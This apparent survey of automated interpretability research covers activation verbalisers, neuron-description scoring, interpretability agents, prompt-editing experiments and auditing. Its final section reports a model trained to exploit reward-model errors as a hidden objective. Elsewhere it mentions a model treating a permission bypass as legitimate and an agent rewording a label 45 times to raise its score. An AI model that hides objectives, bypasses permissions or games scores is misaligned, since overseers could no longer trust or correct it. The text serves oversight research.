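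They also tried rewarding true statements and penalising false ones, as judged by another model. Doing so throughout training made the descriptions vague, but doing so only briefly at the end made checkable statements substantially more accurate, with little loss elsewhere except in detecting injected concepts. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026) also uses preference training to discourage invented details, scoring the output by how well it preserves the content of the source text. Such rewards can stop a verbaliser from inventing details such as a chronicle, but they don't test whether its statements about the model's reasoning are accurate.

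### Reading the activation or guessing the text?

A verbaliser could also be right without revealing anything new. Activations contain a lot of information about the words a model has just read, so a verbaliser may reconstruct the text and answer from it, a shortcut known as *text inversion*. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) found that on some of the tasks used to evaluate verbalisers, descriptions of activations gave no information that a model couldn't get from the input text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that a model with access to the full text would probably do well on all five of their main accuracy tests. Those scores track an NLA's progress during training, but they don't show that the tests require an NLA.

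One control keeps the text the same and changes the model. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) gave identical messages to three models that had each learned to hint at a different secret word. The same NLA gave a different answer for each model, which text inversion cannot explain.

Bazzani and Mossing asked Qwen for the age group of a blog's author, the period of a book and the native language of an essay's author. With almost all of 32 ways of asking, Qwen was more accurate when it read the NLA's descriptions of the activations than when it read the text itself. Descriptions that merely repeated the text should not have helped. Qwen seems to represent these facts while predicting the next word but fail to use them when asked.

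It is harder to tell *why* the model gave an answer. Bazzani and Mossing gave Qwen 30 questions with the correct option marked, then one with a wrong option marked. When Qwen got the last question wrong, they tested whether the mark had caused the error by removing it, and asked a judge to determine from the NLA's description whether the mark was the cause. The judge's accuracy stopped improving after the first 100 training steps, and better NLAs didn't help. Whether a mark caused an error depends on what Qwen would have done without it, and Qwen's activations may contain little information about that. Bazzani and Mossing cite an earlier finding that such tools did not improve predictions of the effects of changing a prompt, compared with using the transcript alone.

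### Is it still the model that explains itself?

Pepper and colleagues' method has the best claim to be self-interpretation because the model that reads the activation is exactly the one that produced it. Oracles and NLAs start as copies of the target but change through training. The target doesn't write or see the description, and it still can't report what the verbaliser found. This separation is useful if the target might lie. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suggest that a verbaliser may report honestly even when the target would not, because the verbaliser is rewarded for conveying the activation.

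However, starting from a copy can make it unclear whether a description comes from the activations or from what the verbaliser had already learned. In the investigation of Haiku, the NLA started as a copy of the model with the hidden motive, so it had already learned about the Oxford study. Its descriptions sometimes named the study, although its training as an NLA included no documents about it. The target may have been representing the study at that moment, or its activations may have represented something vaguer and the verbaliser may have added the name. Running the same NLA on activations from an ordinary Haiku would help distinguish these explanations.

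The reader doesn't have to be an exact copy either. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) found that an NLA trained for one model works on lightly fine-tuned versions of it with little loss in reconstruction. This fits the evidence from Li and colleagues that a shared format matters more than being the same model. Being able to read an activation also doesn't imply an advantage over outsiders. On Bazzani and Mossing's questions about authors and books, Claude Opus 4.8 was much more accurate from the text alone than Qwen was. Opus is far more capable, so this isn't a fair test of privileged access, but an NLA has less to add when a stronger model can read the same text.

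## Can a model work out what the parts of a network do?

An activation verbaliser describes what a network represents at one moment. Learning what a neuron or an attention head does in general requires comparing its behaviour across many texts. A language model can do this without access to its own activations, because it receives the passages, numbers and experimental results as ordinary text. The explainer is therefore usually a large general-purpose model, and the network it explains is usually much smaller.

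### Explain, simulate, score

In 2023, OpenAI used GPT-4 to describe all 307,200 neurons of GPT-2 XL. GPT-4 reads passages that strongly activate a neuron, with the activation marked at each token, and writes a short description of what the neuron responds to. GPT-4 then receives only the description and a set of passages, and predicts the activation at each token on a scale from 0 to 10. Finally, a program scores the description by the correlation between the real activations, a, and the predicted ones, s:

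score = Σ(a − mean a)(s − mean s) / √(Σ(a − mean a)² × Σ(s − mean s)²)

Suppose a neuron responds to "stop" only after "don't", but GPT-4 describes it as responding to "stop". The table shows the real and predicted activations for the passage "Don't stop at this stop", counting each word as one token. The mean is 2 for the real activations and 4 for the predicted ones.

| Token | Real | Predicted | Real − mean | Predicted − mean | Product |
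|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Don't | 0 | 0 | −2 | −4 | 8 |
| stop | 10 | 10 | 8 | 6 | 48 |
| at | 0 | 0 | −2 | −4 | 8 |
| this | 0 | 0 | −2 | −4 | 8 |
| stop | 0 | 10 | −2 | 6 | −12 |

The products add up to 60, so the score is 60/√(80 × 120), or 0.61. A description that mentioned "don't" would score 1. But if the passage had been "Don't stop at this corner", both descriptions would score 1. The research group EleutherAI uses a "stop" feature like this one to argue that the method favours descriptions that are too broad. OpenAI knew of the problem from the start, and credits Leo Gao with discovering a "don't stop" neuron during the project and first noticing that the explanations were overly broad.

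Most of GPT-4's descriptions of neurons scored poorly. Over 1,000 scored at least 0.8, but OpenAI considered most of those neurons uninteresting. GPT-4 did worse than human writers, and its scores were lower for larger models. Its scores improved when it had to think of counterexamples and revise its description after seeing how the neuron responded to them. Even a good description didn't show what effect the neuron had. For example, a neuron that fires on full stops might help the model capitalize the next word or count sentences.

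A stricter score, which Atkinson and Feucht (2024), in *Automated Interpretability*, describe in their class notes on the project, replaces the neuron's activations with the predicted ones and measures how much the target's output changes:

ablation score = 1 − (change with predicted activations) / (change with the neuron's average activation)

This takes a lot of compute, so OpenAI mostly used the correlation. Its researchers also searched for directions in activation space that GPT-4 could describe well. In one layer, the average score was 0.718 for these directions and 0.147 for single neurons, so GPT-4's poor results were partly due to the neurons it had to describe. However, these directions were chosen because they were easy to describe, and they may not be the ones the network uses.

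The research lab Transluce improved the descriptions by writing many for each neuron and keeping the best (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2024, *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*). For one neuron in the last layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a description that mentioned technical or context-specific words scored 0.04, while one that listed word fragments containing "ab" scored 0.86. Transluce described all 458,752 of the model's MLP neurons for about 5 cents each. In a comparison with human experts, the automated descriptions scored 0.61 on average and the human ones 0.55.

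The explainer for this database was a fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini, but a fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored higher. The Llama explainer was a modified copy of the model it was explaining. Its success is not evidence of self-knowledge, though, because it worked from passages with the relevant words highlighted, which any other model could read.

EleutherAI's Delphi, a standard tool for labelling SAE features, uses tests that need less compute. In *detection*, a model uses the description to predict which sentences activate the feature. In *fuzzing*, it judges whether the highlighted words in a sentence are the ones that activate the feature. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* adds *intervention scoring*, which assesses whether the feature's effects on the output are interpretable, and finds that this test accounts for some features that the others miss.

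### High scores for wrong descriptions

Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, examined 300 of the roughly 1,700 GPT-4 descriptions that had scored at least 0.8. They had GPT-3.5 list words and phrases that fitted each description, put them into sentences and checked whether the neuron fired. On average, the neuron fired for 64% of them. They also collected text that made the neuron fire, and the description covered only 50% of it. One neuron, which GPT-4 had described as responding to days of the week, fired on "Wednesday" but not on "Thursday". It also fired in a sentence about Philadelphia and the Declaration of Independence.

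Scores were high because OpenAI tested each description on only ten passages, five that activated the neuron most strongly and five chosen at random. Suppose a neuron fires on "2000" but never on "2001", and GPT-4 describes it as responding to both years. The score will drop only if one of the ten passages contains "2001". If one passage in a thousand does, there is about a 0.5% chance that the five random passages include one. The description will nearly always get a perfect score, even though it is wrong about one of the two years.

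Huang and colleagues also tested whether the neurons affected the model's answers. For a neuron said to represent years, they could replace its value with the one it had for another year while the model completed "The year after 2023 is". They found no evidence that the neurons played the causal role their descriptions implied. The descriptions may still be right about what activates the neurons. If a network spreads information about years over many neurons, changing one would have little effect even if GPT-4 had described it accurately. Huang and colleagues question whether single neurons are the right thing to explain.

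### Letting the model choose its experiments

An interpretability agent, which can choose its own passages, might try "Thursday", find that the neuron stays silent, and revise its description.

To test how well this works, *FIND* (Schwettmann, Rott Shaham and colleagues, 2023) provides over 2,000 functions with known descriptions. Some do arithmetic or rearrange letters. Others imitate parts of a language model, using the open model Vicuna-13B to produce the outputs. The agent, also based on a language model, can choose inputs and see the outputs but cannot look inside the function.

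For example, one function returns a country's capital, or "undefined" if the country is in South America. An agent that tries Japan and Mexico will get Tokyo and Mexico City and may conclude that the function returns every country's capital. If it then tries Peru, it will get "undefined" and can test other countries to see how far the exception extends.

The best agent did better than methods that work from a fixed set of examples, but it still failed to describe 48% of the functions adequately. Schwettmann and colleagues found that the descriptions captured a function's overall behaviour but missed local details. In some numeric functions, for example, the output is wrong only within a short interval. If that interval is 10 units wide and an agent tries ten random numbers between −128 and 128, it will miss the interval about two thirds of the time. The agent has to look for exceptions deliberately,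 even though its earlier results give no clue about where they are.

MAIA, which Rott Shaham and Schwettmann also led, applied the loop to real networks, though they were vision models. The explainer was GPT-4V, a version of GPT-4 that could process images. According to Atkinson and Feucht, it could retrieve the images that most activated a neuron, generate new ones, edit them and keep a log of its experiments. If a neuron's top images all showed dogs on grass, for example, MAIA could generate images of a dog indoors and an empty lawn to test whether the neuron responded to the dog or the grass.

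The researchers compared MAIA with an earlier method that describes a neuron in a single step, and with people who had the same tools. On artificial neurons with known answers, human judges clearly preferred MAIA's descriptions to those of the earlier method and slightly preferred them to those written by people. MAIA was less dependable in practice. *Beyond Top Activations* (2025) ran it with GPT-4o and got no description on the first attempt for about 10 neurons in one vision model and 20 in another. Open models mostly failed to write code that ran.

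### Do experiments lead to better feature labels?

Language models have features that people find hard to describe. *Multi-shot AutoInterp* suggests that some seem uninterpretable only because people and automated methods usually try to explain a feature in one pass. Two projects on Google's Gemma-2 models tested whether a loop of experiments explains features better than a single pass, and got different results.

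*Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, 2026) divides the work between two agents under a supervisor. One searches for features that distinguish groups of prompts, such as Spanish text from other text. The other starts with a one-shot label for a feature and writes 12 prompts that should activate it and 12 similar ones that shouldn't. It scores the label on seven measures and proposes revisions that address the weakest results. The original label for one feature was about technology and troubleshooting, but the agent found while refining it that the feature responds to informal French. The agent never settled on one meaning for another feature, so it reported several.

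A refined label ranked first for 64% of features with GPT-4o mini as the explainer, 79% with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 83% with Claude 4 Sonnet. These figures overstate the benefit, because the original label was ranked against up to four revised ones. A random ranking of five labels would put a revised one first 80% of the time. The French example is better evidence, since the refined label contains information that the original lacks.

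Parkhamchuk and Payne, in *Automating interpretability with agents*, began by checking Delphi's labels for the first 50 features of an SAE for Gemma-2-2B by hand. They judged 19 of them, or 38%, to be inadequate:

- Seven labels were too broad or too narrow.
- Seven described the input when the feature was really about the model's next word.
- Two were false. One feature responds to tokens ending in "u", but its label said "short substrings".
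- Three were accurate but unclear or too long, such as an 89-word label for a feature that needed 14 words.

They then built an agent with tools for each of these problems. It could write counterexamples, look at weaker activations, and *steer* the model by strengthening or weakening a feature to see how the output changed. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote and scored the automated labels, and human interpretability researchers wrote labels for the same features.

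| Labels for 27 features from | Detection | Fuzzing | Average of all scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi | 85.1% | 78.8% | 83.8% |
| The agent | 80.9% | 76.5% | 81.6% |
| Human experts | 58.0% | 58.9% | 67.6% |

The scores for human-written labels suggest that the scoring method is part of the problem. Delphi labelled one feature "The phrase 'so far'" and scored 97.5% on detection. The human label, which also covered "thus far" and "to date", scored 59%. People wrote more careful labels, but the scoring model seems to have had trouble applying the extra conditions. Parkhamchuk and Payne take the results as weak evidence that many SAE features have no good one-sentence description, whoever writes it. Alternatively, a stronger scoring model might have made better use of the detailed labels.

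The agent also made its own mistakes. It often kept refining a bad hypothesis when it should have started again, and sometimes revised a correct explanation into a worse one. It rephrased one feature's label 45 times, trying to raise its score by 2%, without running another experiment. It rarely used steering, the tool best suited to features about the next word, because steering results didn't raise its score. On long runs it forgot earlier findings, although letting it save notes helped. These problems make the loop hard to justify at $0.39 to $1.70 per feature.

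### Finding one feature among 131,072

An investigator may know what concept to look for but not which feature represents it. *SAEScientist-Bench* (Tan, He and colleagues, 2026) tests ten agents on this problem, including some based on much newer models. Each agent receives a concept, such as Portuguese text or cats, and must find the feature in Gemma-2-9B-IT that best represents it. The agent can write texts and see which features they activate. The benchmark then compares the agent's choice with a reference feature, taken from a public collection or chosen by experts.

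The *prominence* score compares how highly the two features rank among all features active on relevant texts. *Selectivity* measures how well the agent's feature separates relevant texts from similar but irrelevant ones, such as English sentences about Portugal. *Steering* measures how much adding the feature's direction to the model's activations pushes its answers towards the concept. The table shows five of the eleven results.

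| Feature chosen by | Prominence | Selectivity | Steering | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 100 | 98.9 | 57.8 | 85.6 |
| Kimi K3 | 74.3 | 92.9 | 30.3 | 65.8 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 75.4 | 91.9 | 29.0 | 65.4 |
| Grok 4.6 | 67.2 | 90.1 | 31.5 | 62.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 51.7 | 90.0 | 30.2 | 57.3 |

Some of the agents' experiments were good, but the agents sometimes misread the results. Claude Opus 5 found a feature that responded strongly to sentences about cats, then tested it on "Copycat killer" and "Catalytic converter". The feature responded to those too, so Opus concluded that it detected the letters "cat" and chose a better one. But when searching for a Portuguese feature, Opus wrote the same sentence in Portuguese, Spanish and English, then submitted a feature that was more active on the English version (4.50) than on the Portuguese one (3.81). GLM-5.2 made a similar mistake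 when searching for a feature for clinical symptoms. Its feature responded strongly to a medical history that mentioned no symptoms, and GLM dismissed this in its report as negligible.

Tan and colleagues emphasise the large gap in steering. But the agents could not run steering experiments during their search, so they had to choose a feature without measuring how well it steered, even though the benchmark scored this too. An agent that could test steering might well close some of the gap. Scores also rose with the models' general ability (rank correlation 0.80), so newer models would probably do better.

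### Can an agent explain a circuit?

Describing one feature doesn't explain how the parts of a network work together. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Tal Haklay and colleagues tested whether Claude Opus 4.1, acting as an agent, could explain the components of circuits that people had already found. The circuits came from GPT-2 Small, GPT-2 Medium, Pythia-160M and LLaMA-7B, which are all much smaller than Claude.

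The study used six published analyses. Two covered the indirect-object task, each in a different target model. In this task, the model has to complete a sentence with "Mary" instead of "John". The others covered comparing years, completing acronyms, recalling the colours of objects and tracking which object is in which box. The circuits ranged from 8 to 64 attention heads. The agent received a list of components and 20 example prompts, so it didn't have to find the circuit itself.

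For each component, the agent starts with information about where the head attends and what its output would make the model produce. It proposes three to five hypotheses, designs experiments to distinguish between them, reads the results and repeats the process until it settles on an answer. It can write its own prompts and patch activations between them. In the indirect-object task, for example, it replaced "gave a drink to" with "talked to" to test whether a head responded specifically to giving. Across all runs, the agent made 6,382 tool calls, about 14 per component. Claude then grouped components whose descriptions suggested they did the same job.

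A judge model, GPT-5, matched each description to one of the human explanations for that circuit. The agent's descriptions agreed with the human ones fairly often, but so did those from the one-shot version, in which Claude read a fixed set of results instead of running its own experiments. Letting the agent choose its experiments did not consistently improve agreement.

### Why agreement with published work proves little

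Haklay and colleagues argue that this comparison is a poor test of either system, partly because the published explanations can be wrong or incomplete. Earlier researchers had called a head in Pythia-160M a "previous-token head", meaning that it attends to the token just before the current one. The agent's experiments didn't consistently show this. When Haklay and colleagues checked the head on 150 ordinary texts, the previous token received the most attention in only 42% of cases. As with circuit-finding algorithms, an answer more accurate than the published one would have lost points for disagreeing with it.

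Claude may also have read the papers. When Haklay and colleagues asked it about the indirect-object circuit without giving it any data, it listed individual heads and their roles. GPT-5, the judge, also recalled the circuit. Claude never mentioned recognising the task during its analysis and mostly avoided the original paper's terminology, so nobody would have noticed this from its reports. For a less familiar circuit, Claude could guess something close to the published explanation from the task alone. Guessing is easier when there are few possible answers. For instance, the analysis of how a model compares years has only two groups of components, so a judge that matched descriptions at random would be right half the time.

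To test how much Claude relied on memory, they mixed its experimental results with shuffled versions:

noisy result = (1 − α) × real result + α × shuffled result

Accuracy barely changed at lower values of α but fell sharply above 0.7, for both the agent and the one-shot version. Noise would have made little difference if Claude were simply reciting the paper, so Claude must have been using the data to some extent. The stable results at lower noise levels are harder to interpret, because Claude might have filled in the gaps from memory or might still have seen the pattern through the noise.

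Comparing final answers also gives the agent no credit for testing its hypotheses on new kinds of sentence, which the one-shot version could not do.

### Swapping heads that supposedly do the same job

Haklay and colleagues propose a test that needs no human explanation. If an agent says that two attention heads do the same job, exchanging their weights should hardly affect the model. Each head has one set of weights that determines where it attends, called KQ, and another that determines what it passes on, called OV. They swap each set separately and compare the model's next-token probabilities before and after:

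distance between two heads = ½ × (√JSD after swapping KQ + √JSD after swapping OV)

JSD, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, is zero if the probabilities stay the same. Next, the *silhouette score* measures whether a head is closer to heads in its own group than to those in other groups. The score is (b − a)/max(a, b), where a is the head's average distance to its own group and b is its average distance to the nearest other group. If a is 0.1 and b is 0.2, the score is 0.5. A negative score means the head is closer to another group than to its own. The table gives the average score for five of the circuits.

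| Circuit | Random groups | Human groups | Agent's groups | One-shot groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object, GPT-2 Small | −0.28 | 0.21 | 0.03 | −0.08 |
| Indirect object, Pythia-160M | −0.24 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.00 |
| Acronyms | −0.18 | 0.16 | −0.02 | 0.00 |
| Coloured objects | −0.28 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Objects in boxes | −0.24 | 0.17 | −0.13 | −0.09 |

Both automated versions grouped heads better than chance but usually worse than people did. Even the human groups scored low, so either heads with nominally the same function differ in important ways or the groups are too coarse. The test also scores only the grouping, so an agent could describe every group incorrectly without lowering its score. Haklay and colleagues present the test as a proof of concept that leaves several of the problems unsolved.

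### Circuits with known answers

Another way to avoid relying on published explanations is to build networks whose circuits are known in advance. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (Khan, Kohli and colleagues, 2026) used 84 such networks, all small transformers. For each one, researchers had written a short program, such as one that counts how often "x" has appeared so far, and trained a transformer to run it with particular components doing particular steps. An agent therefore couldn't recall the answer from a famous paper.

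The HyVE agent observes a component, proposes what it does and tests the proposal by intervening on the network. If the proposal fails the test, HyVE tries again, up to three times. It then assigns the component one of five roles, describes it in words and states what task the whole circuit performs. Two judge models scored the descriptions from 0 to 1, and the lower score counted.

| Explainer | Correct role | Description score | Correct task | Code that ran without error |
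|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 74% | 0.46 | 63% | 52% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 79% | 0.58 | 75% | 93% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 0.59 | 83% | 80% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 67% | 0.25 | 25% | 62% |

The agents did learn something about the components, because they were right more often than the 44% they would have scored by always guessing the most common role. In a closer look at 17 components, the three strongest models nearly always proposed hypotheses that fitted their observations, but they had more trouble testing those hypotheses. GPT-5.4 designed the best tests, but nearly half of its code failed to run. Sonnet's code usually ran, but its tests often left part of the hypothesis unchecked.

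Unlike Haklay and colleagues, Khan and colleagues found that experiments helped. Without the testing stage, the share of tasks that the agent identified fell by 14 percentage points for Gemini, 10 for Sonnet, 3 for GPT-5.4 and 1 for Qwen. The results don't necessarily conflict, because Haklay's one-shot version still received the results of patching experiments, while Khan's comparison removed the tests. Khan's circuits were also harder to guess from memory.

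Khan and colleagues then gave 31 of the tasks to Claude Code, a general coding agent, also running Sonnet 4.6. It identified as many tasks as HyVE but was less accurate about the components. It intervened on the network in only 15 cases. In 12 it relied on observation alone, and in 4 it worked out the task from the examples without loading the model. An agent can therefore describe a circuit's task correctly without explaining the circuit.

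The models ranked differently on a circuit from a real language model, Llama-3-8B. The circuit adds three numbers and has ten components, some of which look important but have little effect. Sonnet described eight components correctly and two partly correctly. GPT-5.4 got six right, three partly right and one wrong. Gemini, which had written the best descriptions for the small networks, got seven wrong, often because it mistook signals that correlate with the answer for causes of it. Ten components are too few to rank the models, but Gemini's result suggests that success on artificial networks may not carry over to real ones.

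### Agents that check interpretability research

If agents produce explanations faster than people can check them, agents may need to do some of the checking too. For *The Story is Not the Science*, Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026) built MechEvalAgent, an agent that reads a project's report, reruns its code and tests whether the findings hold for new data or another model. They tried it on 30 interpretability projects, 20 produced by agents and 10 by people. Half of the agents' projects replicated published work, and the other half pursued open questions.

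Over 90% of the projects had at least one reproducibility failure, and 80% had at least one coherence failure, such as a conclusion that the results didn't support. These rates make the projects look worse than they were, because one failed checklist item was enough to count as a failure, and MechEvalAgent passed a project only if it passed in all three runs. Many failures were technical, such as missing software packages or mismatched array sizes, and occurred in both human and agent projects.

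Others raised doubts about the findings. In a replication of the acronym work, an agent reported a correlation of 0.66 between its circuit's outputs and the full model's. MechEvalAgent got 0.72 and found that the figures differed because the original agent had used only some of the examples. The higher correlation is better for the circuit, but a reader of the original report could not have known that the agent had left examples out.

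MechEvalAgent found 67 of the 87 problems that human reviewers had identified, plus 51 that they had missed. The reviewers were three of the study's authors, and only one of them reviewed each project, so a second reviewer might have caught some of the extra problems. The full system, which ran the code, agreed with the reviewers more than 80% of the time, while versions that could only read the report or the code agreed about 45% of the time.

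## Can a model find out why a model behaves as it does?

An AI agent can explain a model's behaviour without understanding any part of the network. It can change the prompt, run the model again and see whether the behaviour persists. Karvonen and colleagues built a system called CHIVE (Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits) in which agents do this for thousands of behaviours, including Gemma's mistake about the range of randomNum(10, 2).

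### Explaining a behaviour by editing the prompt

CHIVE has four stages:

1. **Sample.** The target model answers each prompt 30 times. Most of the prompts come from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots.
2. **Screen.** Claude Opus 4.6 reads the answers and flags surprising behaviour that occurs in at least 30% of them. It also writes a yes-or-no question for recognising the behaviour, which stays fixed from then on.
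3. **Investigate.** An agent, also based on Opus 4.6, runs 5 to 15 experiments. In each, it edits the prompt and collects 30 new answers, and a separate model counts how many of them show the behaviour.
4. **Verify.** A judge rates from 1 to 10 how well the experiments support the agent's explanation. Karvonen and colleagues used only investigations that scored at least 8 to evaluate other methods.

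The judge is Opus 4.6 again, so it may miss the same errors as the investigator, but the measured rates don't depend on its judgments. An investigation costs about $1–2, excluding the cost of running the target.

The randomNum function multiplies a random fraction by "max", rounds down and adds "min", so "max" is not a maximum. The investigator suspected that the names had misled Gemma and tested this idea against several others.

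| Edit | Answers with the wrong range |
|---|---|
| None | 87% |
| Rename max and min to a and b | 3% |
| Rename them to multiplier and offset | 10% |
| Rename them to range and offset | 20% |
| Rename them to upper and lower | 57% |
| Rename only max | 17% |
| Rename only min | 7% |
| Remove the surrounding code | 93% |
| Add a comment explaining what each parameter does | 73% |
| Ask Gemma to find bugs | 43% |

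The error is common only when both names suggest limits, and the rest of the script doesn't matter. The investigator also considered whether Gemma was avoiding mention of a bug to be helpful, but rejected this because the error persisted when Gemma was asked to find bugs. However, that request halved the error rate, so the names may not be the whole explanation. Karvonen and colleagues expect many of CHIVE's explanations to be partly wrong or incomplete, and rely only on the measured effects of the edits.

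The target's own reasoning doesn't mention some of the causes. Qwen3-8B had to choose two shows from a list of 14 and write a story about them. It always chose *Phineas and Ferb*, which was first on the list, and its chain of thought gave the show's popularity as the reason. When the investigator moved the show to the end, Qwen chose it in only 4 of 30 responses. Like the shoppers who picked the rightmost stockings, Qwen gave a sensible reason and didn't mention the position.

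### Do tools that read activations help?

Karvonen and colleagues used these experiments to test whether interpretability tools help an agent explain behaviour. They turned each experiment into a claim that a certain edit would change how often the behaviour occurred. A claim counted as true if the edit changed the rate by at least 50 percentage points, and as false if the change was 15 points or less. The false claims were plausible, since the investigator had thought them worth testing.

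A predictor model reads the conversation and gives the probability that the claim is true. Some predictors can also query the target's activations up to five times, using an activation oracle, a natural language autoencoder (NLA) or a sparse autoencoder. They cannot edit the prompt or the activations, because that would let them run the experiment instead of predicting its result.

The score, known as AUROC, is the probability that the predictor rates a random true claim above a random false one. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. The table shows the results for 1,294 claims about Gemma-3-27B.

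| What the predictor has | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation only | 0.814 | 0.819 | 0.793 |
| Plus activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.784 |
| Plus NLA | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.654 |
| Plus sparse autoencoder | 0.812 | 0.809 | 0.746 |

No tool helped any predictor, and two made Gemini's predictions much worse. The researchers got the same result with Qwen3-8B as the target, both with and without written reasoning, and with all 4,433 Gemma claims, before they filtered out vague or badly controlled ones. Allowing more queries or token positions made no difference. They also had Claude Fable 5 spend a night optimising each tool's prompts and settings, but the tools still didn't help.

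The tools did change the predictors' estimates, sometimes for the better. In one case, Gemma had recommended MiniLM for building a chatbot, although MiniLM can't generate text. The predictor had to estimate the probability that Gemma would change its recommendation if told the chatbot must reply in natural language. The NLA's descriptions gave no sign that Gemma was representing MiniLM's limitation, so the predictor correctly lowered its estimate from 0.50 to 0.25.

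In another case, a user asked about streamers' goals on Twitch without naming a channel, and Gemma looked up "xqc", a name it had copied from the default setting of an unrelated tool. xQc is a famous streamer, and the NLA's descriptions mentioned famous streamers. Given these descriptions, the predictor wrongly concluded that changing the default would have no effect. Given only the conversation, it had identified the default as the only place the name appeared.

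The descriptions usually covered both the part of the prompt in question and the behaviour, but hardly ever described one as causing the other. A judge model found an explicit statement of the causal link for only three of 479 true claims. It found weaker hints for 47% of true claims and 30% of false ones. Adding these hints to the prediction from the conversation raised AUROC by just 0.001. The NLA also made the predictor answer more often that an edit would have no effect. Its accuracy fell from 73% to 63% on true claims and rose from 74% to 81% on false ones.

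One defence of these tools is that they are meant to suggest hypotheses for other methods to test. Karvonen and colleagues looked at four cases in which an NLA had pointed to a cause, including Claude's replies in Russian and the calculator result it ignored. They described each behaviour to Claude Opus 4.1 and 4.5, which were trained before the NLA work appeared, and asked for five possible causes. Each model named the reported cause among its first three guesses in at least 60% of attempts. However, the researchers already knew the causes when they wrote the descriptions, and may have unintentionally given hints.

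The test also covers only behaviours whose causes someone can find by editing a prompt, and anyone who can do that doesn't need the tools. A commentary in the forum version, *Evaluating Explanations of LLM Behavior In The Wild with Counterfactual Experiments*, calls the test fair and the result a reason to trust the tools less, but says it leaves out the strongest case for them, which is answering questions such as whether a model refrained from serious harm because it suspected it was being tested. Answering that by experiment would require a scenario that gives the model a chance to do serious harm and still looks real, which is very hard to write.

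Karvonen and colleagues add that Anthropic's published safety assessments often describe what a model believed, for instance that it saw bypassing its permissions as legitimate. This is reassuring only if the model would not have bypassed them without that belief, which is again a claim about cause. Karvonen and colleagues recommend treating such claims as suggestive until an experiment confirms them. All three tools read activations, so methods that trace circuits or examine weights might do better.

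### Teaching a model to predict the effect of an edit

The same experiments can serve as training data. After answering a prompt, the target model gets a follow-up question about whether a particular edit would change the behaviour, and it learns to answer "Yes" or "No" correctly. Karvonen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on 36,824 such questions and the much larger Qwen3.5-397B on 40,368. Opus had investigated the smaller model, but the larger one had investigated itself, so its training did not depend on a more capable investigator.

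They then tested the models on planted cues, which were not in the training data. In one test, a user asked who was at fault in a personal dispute and gave an opinion. In the other, an exam question came with a cue such as a professor's suggested answer. The model had to say whether its answer would have changed without the opinion or cue. In each cell below, the first figure is how often it correctly said yes, and the second is how often it said yes when its answer would have stayed the same.

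| Target and test | Target before training | Target after training | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, disputes | 100% / 100% | 82% / 9% | 67% / 12% |
| Qwen3-8B, exam questions | 99% / 99% | 83% / 53% | 75% / 10% |
| Qwen3.5-397B, disputes | 0% / 0% | 11% / 0% | 32% / 3% |
| Qwen3.5-397B, exam questions | 19% / 1% | 45% / 1% | 62% / 3% |

Before training, the small model answered yes to nearly every question and the large one to almost none. Training helped both, though the large model still missed most cases in which the user's opinion had changed its answer. Opus, which read the same conversations without training on Qwen's behaviour, did better on three of the four tests. On new behaviours found by CHIVE, the trained models came within 0.03 AUROC of Opus.

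Catching up with Opus is impressive for an 8-billion-parameter model, but it doesn't show self-knowledge, because the training taught Qwen how it behaves. Llama-3.1-8B predicted Qwen's behaviour just as well after the same training, so both models seem to have learned facts about Qwen that any model could learn from the data. Karvonen and colleagues say that Qwen might gain an advantage in predicting itself with more data, once both models have learned its general habits.

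*Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (Zeng, Assis and Wang, 2026) reached a similar result with nine kinds of question about a model's own behaviour. Even leading models make simple mistakes on these questions. GPT-5.5 correctly answered 623 to an arithmetic problem, but changed its answer to 622 in 9 of 10 attempts when the prompt also contained a short misleading statement. When asked beforehand whether the statement would change its answer, it said no. Training improved three open models' predictions about themselves, but Qwen, when trained on Llama's behaviour, predicted Llama better than Llama itself did. However, another pair, Qwen3-8B and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, did show an advantage for self-prediction on one kind of question.

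A yes-or-no prediction is useful only to someone who already suspects a cause, so Karvonen and colleagues also trained the Qwen models to write CHIVE's explanations of their behaviour. On the planted cues, the larger model became better at citing the cue only when it had affected its behaviour (accuracy rose from 59% to 68%), but the smaller one did not improve. The researchers then gave explanations of other behaviours to a range of models and asked them to predict the effects of edits. The explanations helped weak models but misled strong ones, because they confidently named specific edits that often made no difference.

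### Searching for a flaw that someone planted

CHIVE explains behaviour that shows up in ordinary conversations. A developer may also want to know whether a model has a flaw that rarely shows or that the model hides. Researchers practise looking for such flaws in *auditing games*, where one group plants a flaw in a model and another tries to find it.

Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025) describes the best-known auditing game. Researchers there taught a model about errors in reward models and then trained it to exploit some of them. Anthropic reports that the model also did other things it had been taught that reward models score highly, although it had never been rewarded for them. Four teams investigated the model without knowing anything about its hidden objective, and three found it.

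People can play such a game only once, because afterwards they know the answer, but researchers can run an agent as often as they like. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, from July 2025, introduced an investigator agent that can chat with the target, analyse data and use interpretability tools. It also introduced an agent that builds tests for a behaviour researchers specify and another that searches broadly for worrying behaviour. An unofficial summary with the same title gives the investigator's success rate on the hidden-objective game as 13%.

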